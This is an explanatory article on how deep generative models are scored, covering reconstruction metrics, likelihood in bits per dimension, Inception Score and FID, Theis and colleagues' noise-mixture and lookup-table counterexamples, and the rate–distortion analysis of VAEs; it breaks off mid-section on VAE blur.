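# Reconstruction quality and sample quality in deep generative models, and why they can move in opposite directions

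## What reconstruction, likelihood and sample scores measure

A deep generative model consists of one or more neural networks that learn from a large set of examples how to produce new examples of the same kind. Much of the research on how to score these models concerns images. People use image models to generate pictures, compress them, remove noise and fill in missing parts. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, attributed the difficulty of comparing models to this range of uses.

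Many of these models contain a decoder, a network that turns a list or grid of numbers, called a latent, into an image. A second network, the encoder, can compute a latent from an existing image. The decoder turns that latent into a reconstruction, which should resemble the original. The decoder can also produce a sample, a new image with no corresponding original, from a latent drawn at random from a fixed distribution called the prior.

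Reconstruction scores measure the error between an original image and the model's reconstruction of it. A sample has no original, so sample scores measure how closely a large batch of samples resembles a large batch of real images. Likelihood measures how probable the model makes real images that were not in its training data, and it can be computed without generating an image.

### Five families of model

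*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder maps an image to a narrow Gaussian distribution over latents, and its prior is a standard Gaussian. A VAE can reconstruct images, but it gives only a lower bound on their likelihood, because the exact value requires an integral over all latents that is intractable for a neural decoder.

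*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN). A generator turns random numbers, called a latent, into an image. A discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. The generator produces samples but does not give an explicit probability for any image. The original GAN also has no encoder, so reproducing a given image requires searching for the latent whose output is closest to it.

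A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible steps that turns an image into a latent with as many numbers as the image. Running the chain backwards reconstructs the image exactly, apart from rounding error, even if the flow is untrained. The likelihood is also exact. It is the density of the latent under the prior, corrected for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around the image.

An autoregressive model produces an image one colour value at a time and predicts each value from the ones before it. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) is a well-known example. The product of all the predicted probabilities is the image's exact likelihood under the model, but the basic form has no latent variable, so there is no reconstruction to score.

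A diffusion model is trained to remove varying amounts of Gaussian noise added to real images. To generate an image, it starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Researchers can compute a bound on the likelihood, or treat the denoising as an ordinary differential equation (ODE) and evaluate the likelihood along its path, as *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023) does. The same ODE can map an image to noise and back with little loss. However, many image generators run diffusion on the latents of a separate autoencoder, and in those systems the autoencoder does the reconstruction.

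Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, divides generative models into explicit models, which have a likelihood function, and implicit models, which only generate data. Of the five families covered here, only the GAN is implicit.

### Scores for reconstructions

The oldest and simplest score for a reconstruction is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). It starts from the mean squared error (MSE): subtract each pixel value of the reconstruction from the matching value of the original, square the differences and average them. Then

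PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

where MAX is the largest value a pixel can take. The unit is the decibel (dB), and higher is better. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, MAX² is 65,025, so a mean squared error of 65.025 gives a ratio of 1,000 and a PSNR of 30 dB. That corresponds to a typical error of about eight brightness levels per pixel. Doubling the mean squared error costs 3 dB. Doubling the error of every pixel makes the mean squared error four times as large and costs 6 dB. Lossy image compression commonly falls between 30 and 50 dB, and for a perfect copy the PSNR is infinite.

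Squared error doesn't measure whether two images show the same thing. Theis and colleagues demonstrated this with CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs. They cut a 28 by 28 pixel window out of each of the 50,000 training images, shifted the window diagonally by a pixel or more, and looked for the training image closest to the shifted version in pixel distance. In one example, a barely visible shift of two pixels made a different photograph the closest match. PSNR would therefore be higher for the wrong photograph than for the right one shifted slightly.

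Two other scores are designed to match human perception more closely. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in matching patches of the two images, and equals 1 when the images are identical. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images to a pretrained recognition network and measures the distance between the network's internal responses to them, so lower is better.

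### Likelihood and bits per dimension

To score a model by likelihood, researchers take test images and compute the probability of each under the model. The probabilities are tiny, so the usual report is an average of their logarithms. Larger images also have smaller probabilities simply because they contain more numbers. Bits per dimension removes that effect:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

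Here p(x) is the probability of image x and D is the number of values in it, which for a CIFAR-10 image is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Lower scores are better. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* interprets the score as the number of bits per colour value that a compression scheme built on the model would need, apart from a small overhead. A model that gives all 256 values equal probability scores exactly 8, which means no compression. A model at 3 bits per dimension would shrink a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 bytes to 1,152.

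Dividing by D makes large differences look small. An improvement of 0.01 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 is about 31 bits for the whole image, so the better model gives a typical test image more than a billion times the probability.

Likelihood can be misleading for pixels. Stored pixel values are whole numbers, but flows, diffusion models and many VAEs use a continuous probability density, which has no upper limit. A model could place an extremely narrow spike on each of the 256 possible values. Narrowing the spikes would increase its likelihood without bound, even on test images, and even if the model captured none of the structure of photographs. *Emerging Convolutions for Generative Normalizing Flows* (2019) notes this problem for flows.

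The standard remedy is dequantization, which means adding a random fraction to every pixel value. A pixel of 117 becomes a number somewhere between 117 and 118, and a narrow spike at 117 no longer helps, because the noisy value almost never lands on it. Theis and colleagues showed why the result is a meaningful score. Write q for the model's density and u for noise spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every coordinate. Let Q(x) be the total probability that q places on the unit cell belonging to the whole-number image x, in other words the integral of q(x + u) over all values of u. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of a logarithm can never exceed the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), and therefore

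average over u of log q(x + u) ≤ log Q(x)

The log-likelihood that a benchmark measures on noisy pixels, averaged over the noise, is at most the log-probability of the original digital image. That log-probability cannot rise above zero, so *Flow++* (2019) concludes that training on noisy pixels cannot make the model collapse onto whole-number pixel values. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains that the negative of the measured log-likelihood, in bits, is an upper limit on the number of bits needed to store the original image without loss. An autoregressive model that predicts one of 256 values directly needs no noise, and its score is comparable with that of a continuous model under uniform noise.

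The kind of noise still affects the measured likelihood. *Flow++* replaces evenly spread noise with noise whose shape the model learns, which tightens the inequality. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) describes an additional mismatch for diffusion models, which are trained with Gaussian noise around each image, while the standard evaluation uses evenly spread noise. *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* attributes poor likelihoods under evenly spread noise to this mismatch, and reports slightly better likelihoods with a clipped Gaussian than with learned noise. Small gaps between published likelihoods may therefore come from the evaluation rather than the models.

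### Scores for samples

A GAN has no density to evaluate, so Goodfellow and colleagues used Parzen window estimation as a substitute. They placed a small Gaussian on each generated sample and computed the likelihood of test images under the sum of these Gaussians. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their GAN reached 225 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Parzen window estimation turned out to be a bad substitute. Theis and colleagues report that on the same test, a simple model based on k-means, a method for sorting data into clusters, scores 313, higher than the 243 scored by samples from the true distribution.

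Human judges are the obvious alternative. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, hired annotators online to tell generated images from real ones, and found that the results changed drastically once the annotators received feedback on their mistakes. The paper therefore proposed an automatic measure, the Inception Score (IS). It relies on Inception, an image classifier whose training data came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each sample x the classifier returns a set of label probabilities, p(y|x). Averaging these over all samples gives p(y), the overall mix of labels. The score is

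IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The divergence is large when the classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary widely across images. If a generator makes equal numbers of images in ten categories and the classifier is certain of every one, the score is 10. If it makes the same image every time, the score is 1, the minimum. With 1,000 categories, the maximum is 1,000. Salimans and colleagues advise using a large batch, such as 50,000 samples, because part of the score depends on variety.

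No real image enters that formula. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, named this as the drawback of the Inception Score and proposed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) instead. The procedure passes real images and 50,000 generated ones through an Inception network and records the responses of its last pooling layer, a list of 2,048 numbers per image that describes visual content more abstractly than pixels do. It then computes the mean and the covariance (how the numbers vary, singly and together) of each group. With a and A for the mean and covariance of the real images, and b and B for those of the generated images,

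FID = ‖a − b‖² + Tr( A + B − 2(AB)^½ )

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of a matrix. This is the squared Fréchet distance between two Gaussian distributions that have these means and covariances, and lower is better.

For a single feature, the FID formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature has a standard deviation of 2 in real images and only 1 in the samples, the FID is 1 even when the means are equal. Lack of variety in the samples therefore raises the FID directly. Borji notes that a model that produces a single image for each category can have a high Inception Score but will have a bad FID. Heusel and colleagues lowered one GAN's best FID on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, from 21.4 to 12.5 by giving its two networks separate learning rates. Neither the Inception Score nor the FID always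 agrees with what people see in the images.

FID compares a set of real images with a second set, which can come from any source. Work on autoencoders uses it in two ways. Generation FID (gFID) compares real images with samples. Reconstruction FID (rFID) compares real images with reconstructions, which the autoencoder produces by encoding and decoding a set of real images.

rFID compares the feature statistics of the reconstructions as a group with those of the reference images. It does not measure whether each reconstruction matches its own original. Suppose an autoencoder shuffled the test set, returning a different photograph for each input and using every photograph once. With the same test set as the reference, the rFID would be zero, but the PSNR would be very low. Slightly blurred copies would have small pixel errors and therefore a high PSNR, but their feature statistics would differ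 from those of sharp photographs, which would raise the rFID. PSNR is thus the better guide to faithfulness, while rFID is the better guide to whether the reconstructions look like real images as a group.

### Rate and distortion

Two further terms come from the theory of lossy compression. Rate is the amount of information that the latent carries about the input, and distortion is the error that remains after decoding. They correspond to the two parts of the training objective that Kingma and Welling derived for the VAE. With the sign reversed so that smaller is better, the objective reads

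−log p(x) ≤ distortion + rate

The distortion is the average of −log p(x|z), where z is a latent sampled from the encoder's distribution for image x, and p(x|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to x given z. If the decoder assumes Gaussian errors with fixed variance, the distortion is the average squared error times a constant, plus another constant, so lower distortion generally means higher PSNR. The rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior.

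With a single latent coordinate, the rate is zero if the encoder gives every image the same distribution as the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the decoder receives no information about which image went in. If the distribution for some image has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the rate is about 3.3 bits. Halving that standard deviation adds almost exactly one more bit, because the encoder then locates the image twice as precisely.

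A more precise latent code lowers the distortion but raises the rate, and the bound on likelihood depends only on their sum. Two VAEs can therefore have the same bound in bits per dimension even though one reconstructs its inputs much more accurately than the other.

The table sets out the main scores. Rate is not among them because it has no better direction of its own.

| Score | Input | Not measured | Better |
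|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | An image and its reconstruction | Whether the errors are visible to people | Higher |
| SSIM | An image and its reconstruction | Quality of samples | Higher |
| LPIPS | An image and its reconstruction | Quality of samples | Lower |
| Bits per dimension | Test images and their probabilities under the model | Appearance of samples | Lower |
| IS | Classifier labels for samples | Resemblance to the real images; variety within a category | Higher |
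| gFID | Features of samples and of real images | Anything beyond the mean and covariance of the features | Lower |
| rFID | Features of reconstructions and of real images | Whether each reconstruction matches its own original | Lower |

PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and rFID all test a decoder on latents that an encoder has computed from real images. IS and gFID test it on latents sampled from the prior or from a second model, such as a diffusion model, that has learned to imitate the encoder's output. Training on reconstructions fits the decoder only to the encoder's latents, whose distribution (the aggregated posterior) may differ from that of the sampled latents. An autoencoder may therefore reconstruct every photograph in a test set faithfully and still decode a sampled latent into a blur. A GAN's generator may produce a convincing face from almost any sampled latent, even if no latent reproduces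 the face of a particular person. Why reconstruction and sample quality improve together in some models and move in opposite directions in others is an open question.

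## A model that is 99 percent noise and still has a high likelihood

A better likelihood does not necessarily bring better samples, and good samples do not necessarily indicate a good likelihood, even though a perfect model of photographs would have both the best possible likelihood and perfect samples. Theis and colleagues showed this with a few simple formulas, without training a network.

### Mixing a good model with noise

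Take a model with density p that gives unseen photographs a high likelihood, and a useless model with density q that produces white noise. Combine them into a model that draws each sample from p with probability 0.01 and from q with probability 0.99. Its density is

m(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

On average, 99 of every 100 samples are noise, yet the likelihood hardly changes. Since q(x) cannot be negative, leaving it out can only make the sum smaller, and therefore

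log m(x) ≥ log( 0.01 p(x) ) = log p(x) − log 100

The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.61, so no image loses more than 4.61 nats of log-likelihood, however bad q is. That is 6.64 bits, or about 0.002 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions. *Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (2025) lists the diffusion model VDM at 2.65 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, or about 8,141 bits per image. Replacing VDM with a mixture of 1 percent VDM and 99 percent noise would raise that total by less than 0.1 percent.

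Theis and colleagues credit the argument to a 2015 workshop paper by van den Oord and Dambre. The argument works because the loss in log-likelihood depends only on the weight of p, while the total grows with the number of values in the image. Even with a weight of one in a million, the loss is only 13.8 nats, or 0.006 bits per dimension. A batch of 50,000 samples from that model would probably contain no photographs.

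### A lookup table with good samples

The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. Store N training images x₁ to x_N, and generate a sample by picking one at random and adding Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation ε:

t(x) = (1/N) · Σ N(x; xₙ, ε²I)

If ε is small enough, the noise is invisible and every sample looks like a photograph. But the likelihood of unseen images is very low, because those images are not in the table. If ε is one brightness level and the closest stored image differs from a test image by a typical 30 levels per value, the table's negative log-likelihood on that test image is about 650 bits per dimension, compared with 8 for uniform noise.

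Theis and colleagues then replaced the noise with the lookup table, giving it a weight of 0.99 and the good density a weight of 0.01. Nearly all samples from this model are convincing photographs, and its likelihood is still within 4.61 nats of the good model's. Adding a lookup table to any model therefore makes its samples realistic and barely lowers its likelihood.

The combined model produces almost no new images, but inspecting its samples might not reveal this. The usual check for copying compares each sample with the closest training image in pixel distance. A table of slightly shifted training photographs would pass this check, since a shift of two pixels can be enough to make a different photograph the closest match. FID would probably also be low, because the stored images have nearly the same feature statistics as other photographs from the same source. *What makes an image realistic?*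 (Theis, 2024) accepts that a memorised training image is realistic, since nobody could tell a single one from a new photograph.

### Why the noise does little harm in other tasks

A model that produces noise 99 percent of the time sounds useless, but many tasks start from a real image. In classification the model predicts a label y for an image x, and in inpainting it predicts the missing pixels y from the visible ones x. The mixture's prediction is

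α p(y|x) + (1 − α) q(y|x), with α = σ( ln p(x) − ln q(x) − ln 99 )

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The weight α is the probability that x came from the good component, given what x looks like. Before x is available this probability is 1 percent.

Suppose p scores 2.65 bits per dimension on a photograph, which is VDM's score, and q is uniform noise, which scores 8. Over 3,072 values, the difference of 5.35 bits comes to about 11,400 nats in favour of p. The noise's larger prior weight offsets only ln 99, or 4.6 nats, of that. Given the photograph, the weight on the noise component, 1 − α, is therefore below 10^(−4,900), and the mixture classifies the photograph exactly as p alone would. In inpainting, half an image would still leave p ahead by thousands of nats. Compression needs at most 6.64 extra bits per image. Sampling is the exception because it starts without an image, so the noise keeps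 its 99 percent weight.

### What each divergence favours when the model is too simple

Theis and colleagues also examined what happens when training has to choose between bad options. Maximising the average log-likelihood is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data distribution P to the model distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = average over x from P of log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The original GAN training approximately minimises a different quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

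JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

If the model can match the data exactly, both divergences reach zero when it does. Theis and colleagues fitted a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of several Gaussians, which it could not match exactly. The Gaussian that minimised KL(P‖Q) covered all the data and a good deal of empty space. The one that minimised the Jensen–Shannon divergence fitted one mode (a peak of the data density) and missed the rest.

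A one-dimensional example shows why. Half the data come from a Gaussian centred at −5 and half from one centred at 5, each with standard deviation 1. The table compares two possible fits, with divergences in nats. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with P and Q exchanged.

| Fitted Gaussian | KL(P‖Q) | JS(P, Q) | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 5.1 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 3.7 |
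| Mean 5, standard deviation 1 | 24.3 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

The narrow Gaussian gives almost no density to the half of the data around −5, so P/Q is enormous there and KL(P‖Q) rises to 24.3. The broad Gaussian avoids this penalty, but only about 39 percent of its samples fall within two units of either centre, compared with 95 percent of the data. Its density is highest at zero, where there is almost no data.

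The Jensen–Shannon divergence limits the penalty for ignoring data. M is at least half of P, so log(P/M) cannot exceed log 2. In this example, this limit makes the narrow fit slightly better than the broad one.

When the modes are closer together, the contrast is weaker. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) fitted one Gaussian to a mixture with a third of its weight in a narrow peak at −1 and two thirds in a wide one at 2. Minimising KL(P‖Q) gave a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 1.83, the same as those of the whole mixture. Minimising KL(Q‖P) gave 1.58 and 1.63. The Jensen–Shannon fit lay in between, at 1.31 and 1.75, so it did not concentrate on a single peak.

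### The Parzen window results

Theis and colleagues tested Parzen window estimation, the early substitute for a GAN's likelihood, on a deliberately bad model. They used k-means to sort the MNIST training digits into 10,000 clusters, kept the average image of each cluster, and drew 10,000 of these averages at random, with repeats. These samples scored 313 nats, ahead of the real digits (243) and the GAN (225). The k-means model's actual log-likelihood is minus infinity, because it gives zero probability to any image other than those averages.

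The k-means model probably scored high because an average of several digits lacks the peculiarities of each, and so tends to lie closer to an unseen digit than another real digit does. A moment-matching network, which generated latents for an autoencoder to decode, also scored higher than real data, at 282.

Using more samples does not solve the problem. Theis and colleagues applied the method to a Gaussian model of patches only 6 by 6 pixels, where they could compute the true likelihood. The estimate was still far off even with a very large number of samples. Nowozin and colleagues found that repeated runs on MNIST could differ by up to 50 nats, well above the 18-nat gap between the GAN and the real digits in the earlier results.

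In decision theory, a scoring function is improper if another distribution can score better than the true one. Visual inspection at least does not have this defect, since real images do very well on it. Theis and colleagues therefore advised against Parzen estimates unless an application specifically calls for that loss.

### Huszár's argument against maximum likelihood

Theis and colleagues concluded that the training objective should suit the application. In *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) applied this to models whose only purpose is to produce realistic samples, and argued that maximum likelihood is the wrong objective for them. His argument does not cover compression, denoising or other uses.

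He began with how people judge a sample, which is to look at it without an original beside it. He assumed that an image looks worse the more surprising it is to the viewer, and that the viewer's expectations match the real distribution P. The quantity to minimise is then the average of −log P(x) over the model's samples. A model could do that by producing the single most probable image every time, so Huszár added a reward for variety, the entropy of Q. The result is

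KL(Q‖P) = average over x from Q of [ log Q(x) − log P(x) ]

This is the reverse KL divergence, shown in the last column of the table. Maximum likelihood averages over real images and heavily penalises any to which the model gives almost no probability, whereas reverse KL averages over the model's samples and heavily penalises any that would be nearly impossible as real images. A model that is too simple can therefore achieve its lowest reverse KL by concentrating on one mode and leaving out the rest, and the penalty for leaving them out is often small. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, proves that if the components of a mixture do not overlap, a model that reproduces just one of them has a reverse KL of −log w, where w is that component's weight. In the example above, w is one half, which gives the 0.69.

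Huszár considered reverse KL impractical as a training objective because it requires the value of P at every sample, and researchers have only a finite set of real images. He proposed a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence that moves gradually from one direction of KL to the other. In a GAN, this corresponds to changing the proportion of real and generated images used to train the discriminator. An ordinary GAN uses equal numbers of each, which places it between the two extremes, and Huszár thought this explained why its samples look more realistic.

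Huszár's assumption about surprise is doubtful. Theis points out that models of natural images generally give a high probability to a flat image, which doesn't look like a typical photograph. He proposes a different measure of realism, −log P(x) minus the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x. A flat image has a very short program, so it scores badly. This measure can't be computed exactly, but Theis shows that a version of it for batches of samples approaches KL(Q‖P) per image as the batch grows. This gives Huszár's objective some support even without his assumption about viewers.

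His explanation of GANs has held up less well. Nowozin and colleagues trained the same GAN architecture on photographs of classrooms with three different divergences, including KL(P‖Q), and found the samples equally realistic. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) cites such results as evidence that the choice of divergence does not explain why GAN images are sharp. It adds that GANs often produce fewer modes than they have the capacity for. Reverse KL would not explain this either, and the tutorial suggests that a defect in the training procedure may be the cause. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) reports that GANs learned distributions in situations where the theory of divergence minimisation predicted they would fail.

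Later work on diffusion models gives mixed evidence on the advice. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, share Huszár's diagnosis that maximum likelihood spreads density too widely when a model has limited capacity. They fine-tuned a trained diffusion model with a GAN-style loss and lowered its FID on CIFAR-10 from 1.79 to 1.30. Xu, Nie and Vahdat (2025), in *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching*, studied one-step generators trained to imitate a slow diffusion model. Reverse KL was practical with a diffusion model as the target, and was the standard objective, but they got better results with forward KL and Jensen–Shannon.

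### Whether trained models behave this way

Nobody trains a model that is 99 percent noise, and maximum likelihood would remove the noise if the mixing weight were adjustable. Expectation–maximisation, the standard algorithm for fitting mixtures, sets each component's weight to its average posterior weight over the training images. For the good component that average is almost exactly 1, so a single step would remove nearly all the noise. The constructions are counterexamples which prove that neither score guarantees the other, but they don't show how often the two diverge in trained networks.

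Diffusion models learn the gradient of the log-density, known as the score function, which is insensitive to the mixing weight where p dominates the mixture. There, the log-density is log p(x) − log 100, and the constant, which comes from the mixing weight, doesn't affect the gradient. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, show why diffusion models can still learn the right weights. Training also covers noisy versions of the data, in which the components overlap and the gradient does depend on the weights. A badly chosen noise schedule can weaken this effect and lead the model to produce some modes too often.

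A milder version of the noisy mixture occurs in language models. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) treats a language model's prediction for each word as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. The uniform part prevents an infinite penalty when an unexpected word appears. This is an idealisation for neural networks, but older models that count word sequences do include such a term. If the uniform part has a weight of 1 percent, it raises the loss by at most 0.01 nats per word, yet a 500-word sample has a 99 percent chance of containing at least one random word. The paper shows a model based on five-word sequences producing nonsense after such a word, because it has no counts for the new context.

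For images, some evidence suggests that likelihood and sample quality usually go together. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Gerhard and colleagues, in which models with better likelihoods also produced samples that were better at fooling people. However, the images were small patches, and all the models had been trained to minimise KL(P‖Q). In *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, models with better likelihoods often had slightly worse FIDs on CIFAR-10 and 32×32 ImageNet, but their samples looked the same to the eye. Researchers have produced larger gaps between likelihood and sample quality by mixing a trained VAE with noise, and by training an invertible network once for likelihood and once for realism.

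## Variational autoencoders that reconstruct well and sample badly

A VAE can reconstruct its inputs almost perfectly and still decode randomly drawn latents into unrecognisable images. The same decoder produces both the reconstructions and the samples, so the difference in quality must come from the latents it receives. Splitting the VAE's training objective into its parts makes the difference between the two sets of latents measurable.

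### Information and mismatch

For an image x, let q(z|x) be the encoder's distribution over latents z, p(z) the prior, and p(x|z) the probability that the decoder gives to x. Under the model, some latents are likelier than others to have produced x. Their distribution, p(z|x), is the true posterior, and the encoder only approximates it. By Bayes' rule, p(x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(z|x) for every z. Taking logarithms and averaging over latents drawn from the encoder turns this into

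−log p(x) = average of −log p(x|z) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

The first two terms on the right are the distortion and the rate. The third subtracts a KL divergence, which is intractable but never negative, so dropping it gives the bound −log p(x) ≤ distortion + rate. The negative of that sum is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which VAE training maximises.

The rate can itself be split. Let q(z) be the aggregated posterior, which is the average of q(z|x) over all images. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm, and then averaging over images, gives

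average rate = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

I(x; z) is the mutual information, which measures how much a latent reveals about the image it came from, and accurate reconstruction requires it. The KL term measures the mismatch between the prior and the aggregated posterior, which is the distribution of the encoder's latents across all images. This mismatch does not help reconstruction. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (Bauer and Mnih, 2019) credits this decomposition to a 2016 workshop paper by Hoffman and Johnson, and describes the mismatch in terms of "holes", regions where the prior has high density but the aggregated posterior has very low density. The decoder is almost never trained on latents from a hole, and it typically turns them into images that do not resemble the data.

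Suppose a dataset contains only two images, A and B. The encoder places A at z = −3 and B at z = +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the prior is a standard Gaussian. The codes are so far apart that the decoder can reproduce both images perfectly. But only about 0.6 percent of draws from the prior fall within 0.3 of either code. Most fall nearer to zero, where the decoder was not trained, and a smooth network would probably output a blend of A and B.

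For a Gaussian code with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the rate is

½ ( μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1 ) = ½ ( 9 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1 ) = 6.31 nats

Telling two equally common images apart takes ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. The other 5.61 nats are mismatch.

Training does discourage this arrangement, because the mismatch is part of the rate. Suppose the encoder moves the codes to −0.95 and +0.95 and widens them to a standard deviation of 0.32. The decoder still confuses the two images less than 0.2 percent of the time, but the rate drops to 1.14 nats, and about 94 percent of prior draws now land within three standard deviations of a code. *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (Asperti and Trentin, 2020) uses a simple check for the mismatch, called the variance law. For each latent coordinate, the average of μ² plus the average of σ² should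 be 1. The wide codes give 1.00 and the narrow ones 9.01. A model can pass the check and still have holes, since a distribution with several separate peaks can also have a variance of 1.

Bauer and Mnih measured part of the mismatch in a small VAE trained on MNIST. They froze the encoder and decoder and trained a small extra network to accept or reject draws from the prior, so that the accepted draws were distributed more like the encoder's latents. Because the encoder and decoder had not changed, the distortion stayed at 63.2 nats, while the rate fell from 25.8 to 24.1. The original mismatch was therefore at least about 1.7 nats. The network accepted only about 2 percent of draws, but some of those it rejected were good latents from regions where the prior produces too many. They then ranked 10,000 draws by their probability of acceptance. The highest-ranked draws decoded to digits with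 almost no artefacts, and the lowest-ranked to poor digits.

### The rate–distortion plane

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, plot every VAE as a point, with its average rate R on one axis and its average distortion D on the other. Let H be the entropy of the data, the smallest average number of nats in which any code could describe an image. Then for any encoder, decoder and prior,

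H − D ≤ I(x; z) ≤ R

The right-hand inequality holds because the rate equals the information plus the mismatch, which is never negative. The left-hand inequality holds because a decoder needs at least H − D nats of information about an image to reach distortion D. Together they imply D + R ≥ H, so no VAE can lie below the line D + R = H.

The auto-encoding limit is at one end of the diagonal, where D = 0 and R = H. The latent contains everything about the image, and the decoder reproduces it exactly. The auto-decoding limit is at the other end, where R = 0 and D = H. The encoder maps every image to the same latent distribution, so the decoder has to be a complete generative model by itself. An autoregressive decoder can come close to this limit. Its samples can be perfect, but its reconstruction of an image is only another random sample.

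All models on the diagonal have the same ELBO, −H, so the ELBO cannot tell a perfect copier from a model that ignores its input. On the diagonal both inequalities become equalities, which means that the prior equals the aggregated posterior and the decoder gives exactly the right probabilities for each latent. Samples then follow the true data distribution everywhere on the line, including at the auto-encoding limit. In an ideal VAE, therefore, good reconstruction and good sampling do not conflict. For a real model, the distance above the diagonal has two sources:

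D + R − H = KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ) + average error of the decoder

The decoder's error is the KL divergence from the true distribution of images that share a latent to the decoder's distribution, averaged over the encoder's latents. A VAE that reconstructs well and samples badly has a large first term.

Alemi and colleagues illustrated the ambiguity of the ELBO with an artificial dataset in which each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about a hidden binary variable. A flexible VAE trained on the ELBO reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly with a rate of 0.0002 nats, so its latents carried practically no information. They then trained the same model to minimise distortion at a target rate of 0.5 nats. It reproduced the data distribution just as well, reached a rate of 0.4999 nats, and recovered the hidden variable.

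### Changing the weight of the rate

A common modification, the β-VAE, minimises D + βR, so training adds a nat of rate only if this lowers the distortion by more than β nats. A β below 1 moves the model towards auto-encoding, and a β above 1 towards auto-decoding.

Alemi and colleagues trained 12 combinations of encoder, decoder and prior on a black-and-white version of MNIST, with β between 0.1 and 10, in 209 runs. The lowest D + R was 80.2 nats, at a rate of zero, so the entropy H is at most 80.2 nats. The table shows results for one combination, which had a simple encoder, an autoregressive decoder and a flexible prior called the VampPrior, a mixture of the encoder's outputs for a set of learned artificial images.

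| β | Rate | Distortion | Sum | Reconstructions | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly exact | Very poor |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | Right digit in the right style | Visibly degraded |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Usually the right digit, with altered details | Very good |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Unrelated to the input | Good |

At β = 1.0, the model reconstructed a 2 as a similar 2 with a loop at the bottom. At β = 1.1, it reconstructed an 8 as a 3.

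These figures also give an estimate of how large the holes were. The latents cannot carry more information than the images contain, which is at most 80.2 nats, so at least 76 of the 156 nats of rate must be mismatch. If the mismatch is about the same for every image, the probability that a prior draw lands where the encoder puts its latents is roughly e^(−76), or 1 in 10³³. The same rule gives 0.4 percent for the two-image example, where the actual probability was 0.6 percent. The flexible prior was far from flexible enough, and at β = 0.1 the objective gave each nat of mismatch only a tenth of its normal weight. Alemi and colleagues found that all their architectures fell far short of the theoretical limit at high rates, and they attributed this to the priors.

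Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern on MNIST in *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*. A higher weight on the rate improved the samples and worsened the reconstructions, both measured by FID.

Models with similar ELBOs can have very different rates and distortions. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, Alemi and colleagues obtained 14 models with a D + R below 91.2 nats, all within about 0.8 nats of the best. The models' rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats. They therefore advise researchers to report rate and distortion separately instead of only the ELBO.

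### Why VAE images are often blurry

Holes are not the only reason for bad samples. VAEs are known for blurry images, and much of the blur appears in their reconstructions too. The usual decoder for colour images outputs a mean image f(z) and assumes Gaussian errors with the same variance γ for every one of the d pixel values. Its distortion is the average over the encoder's latents of

‖x − f(z)‖² / (2γ) + (d/2) ln(2πγ)

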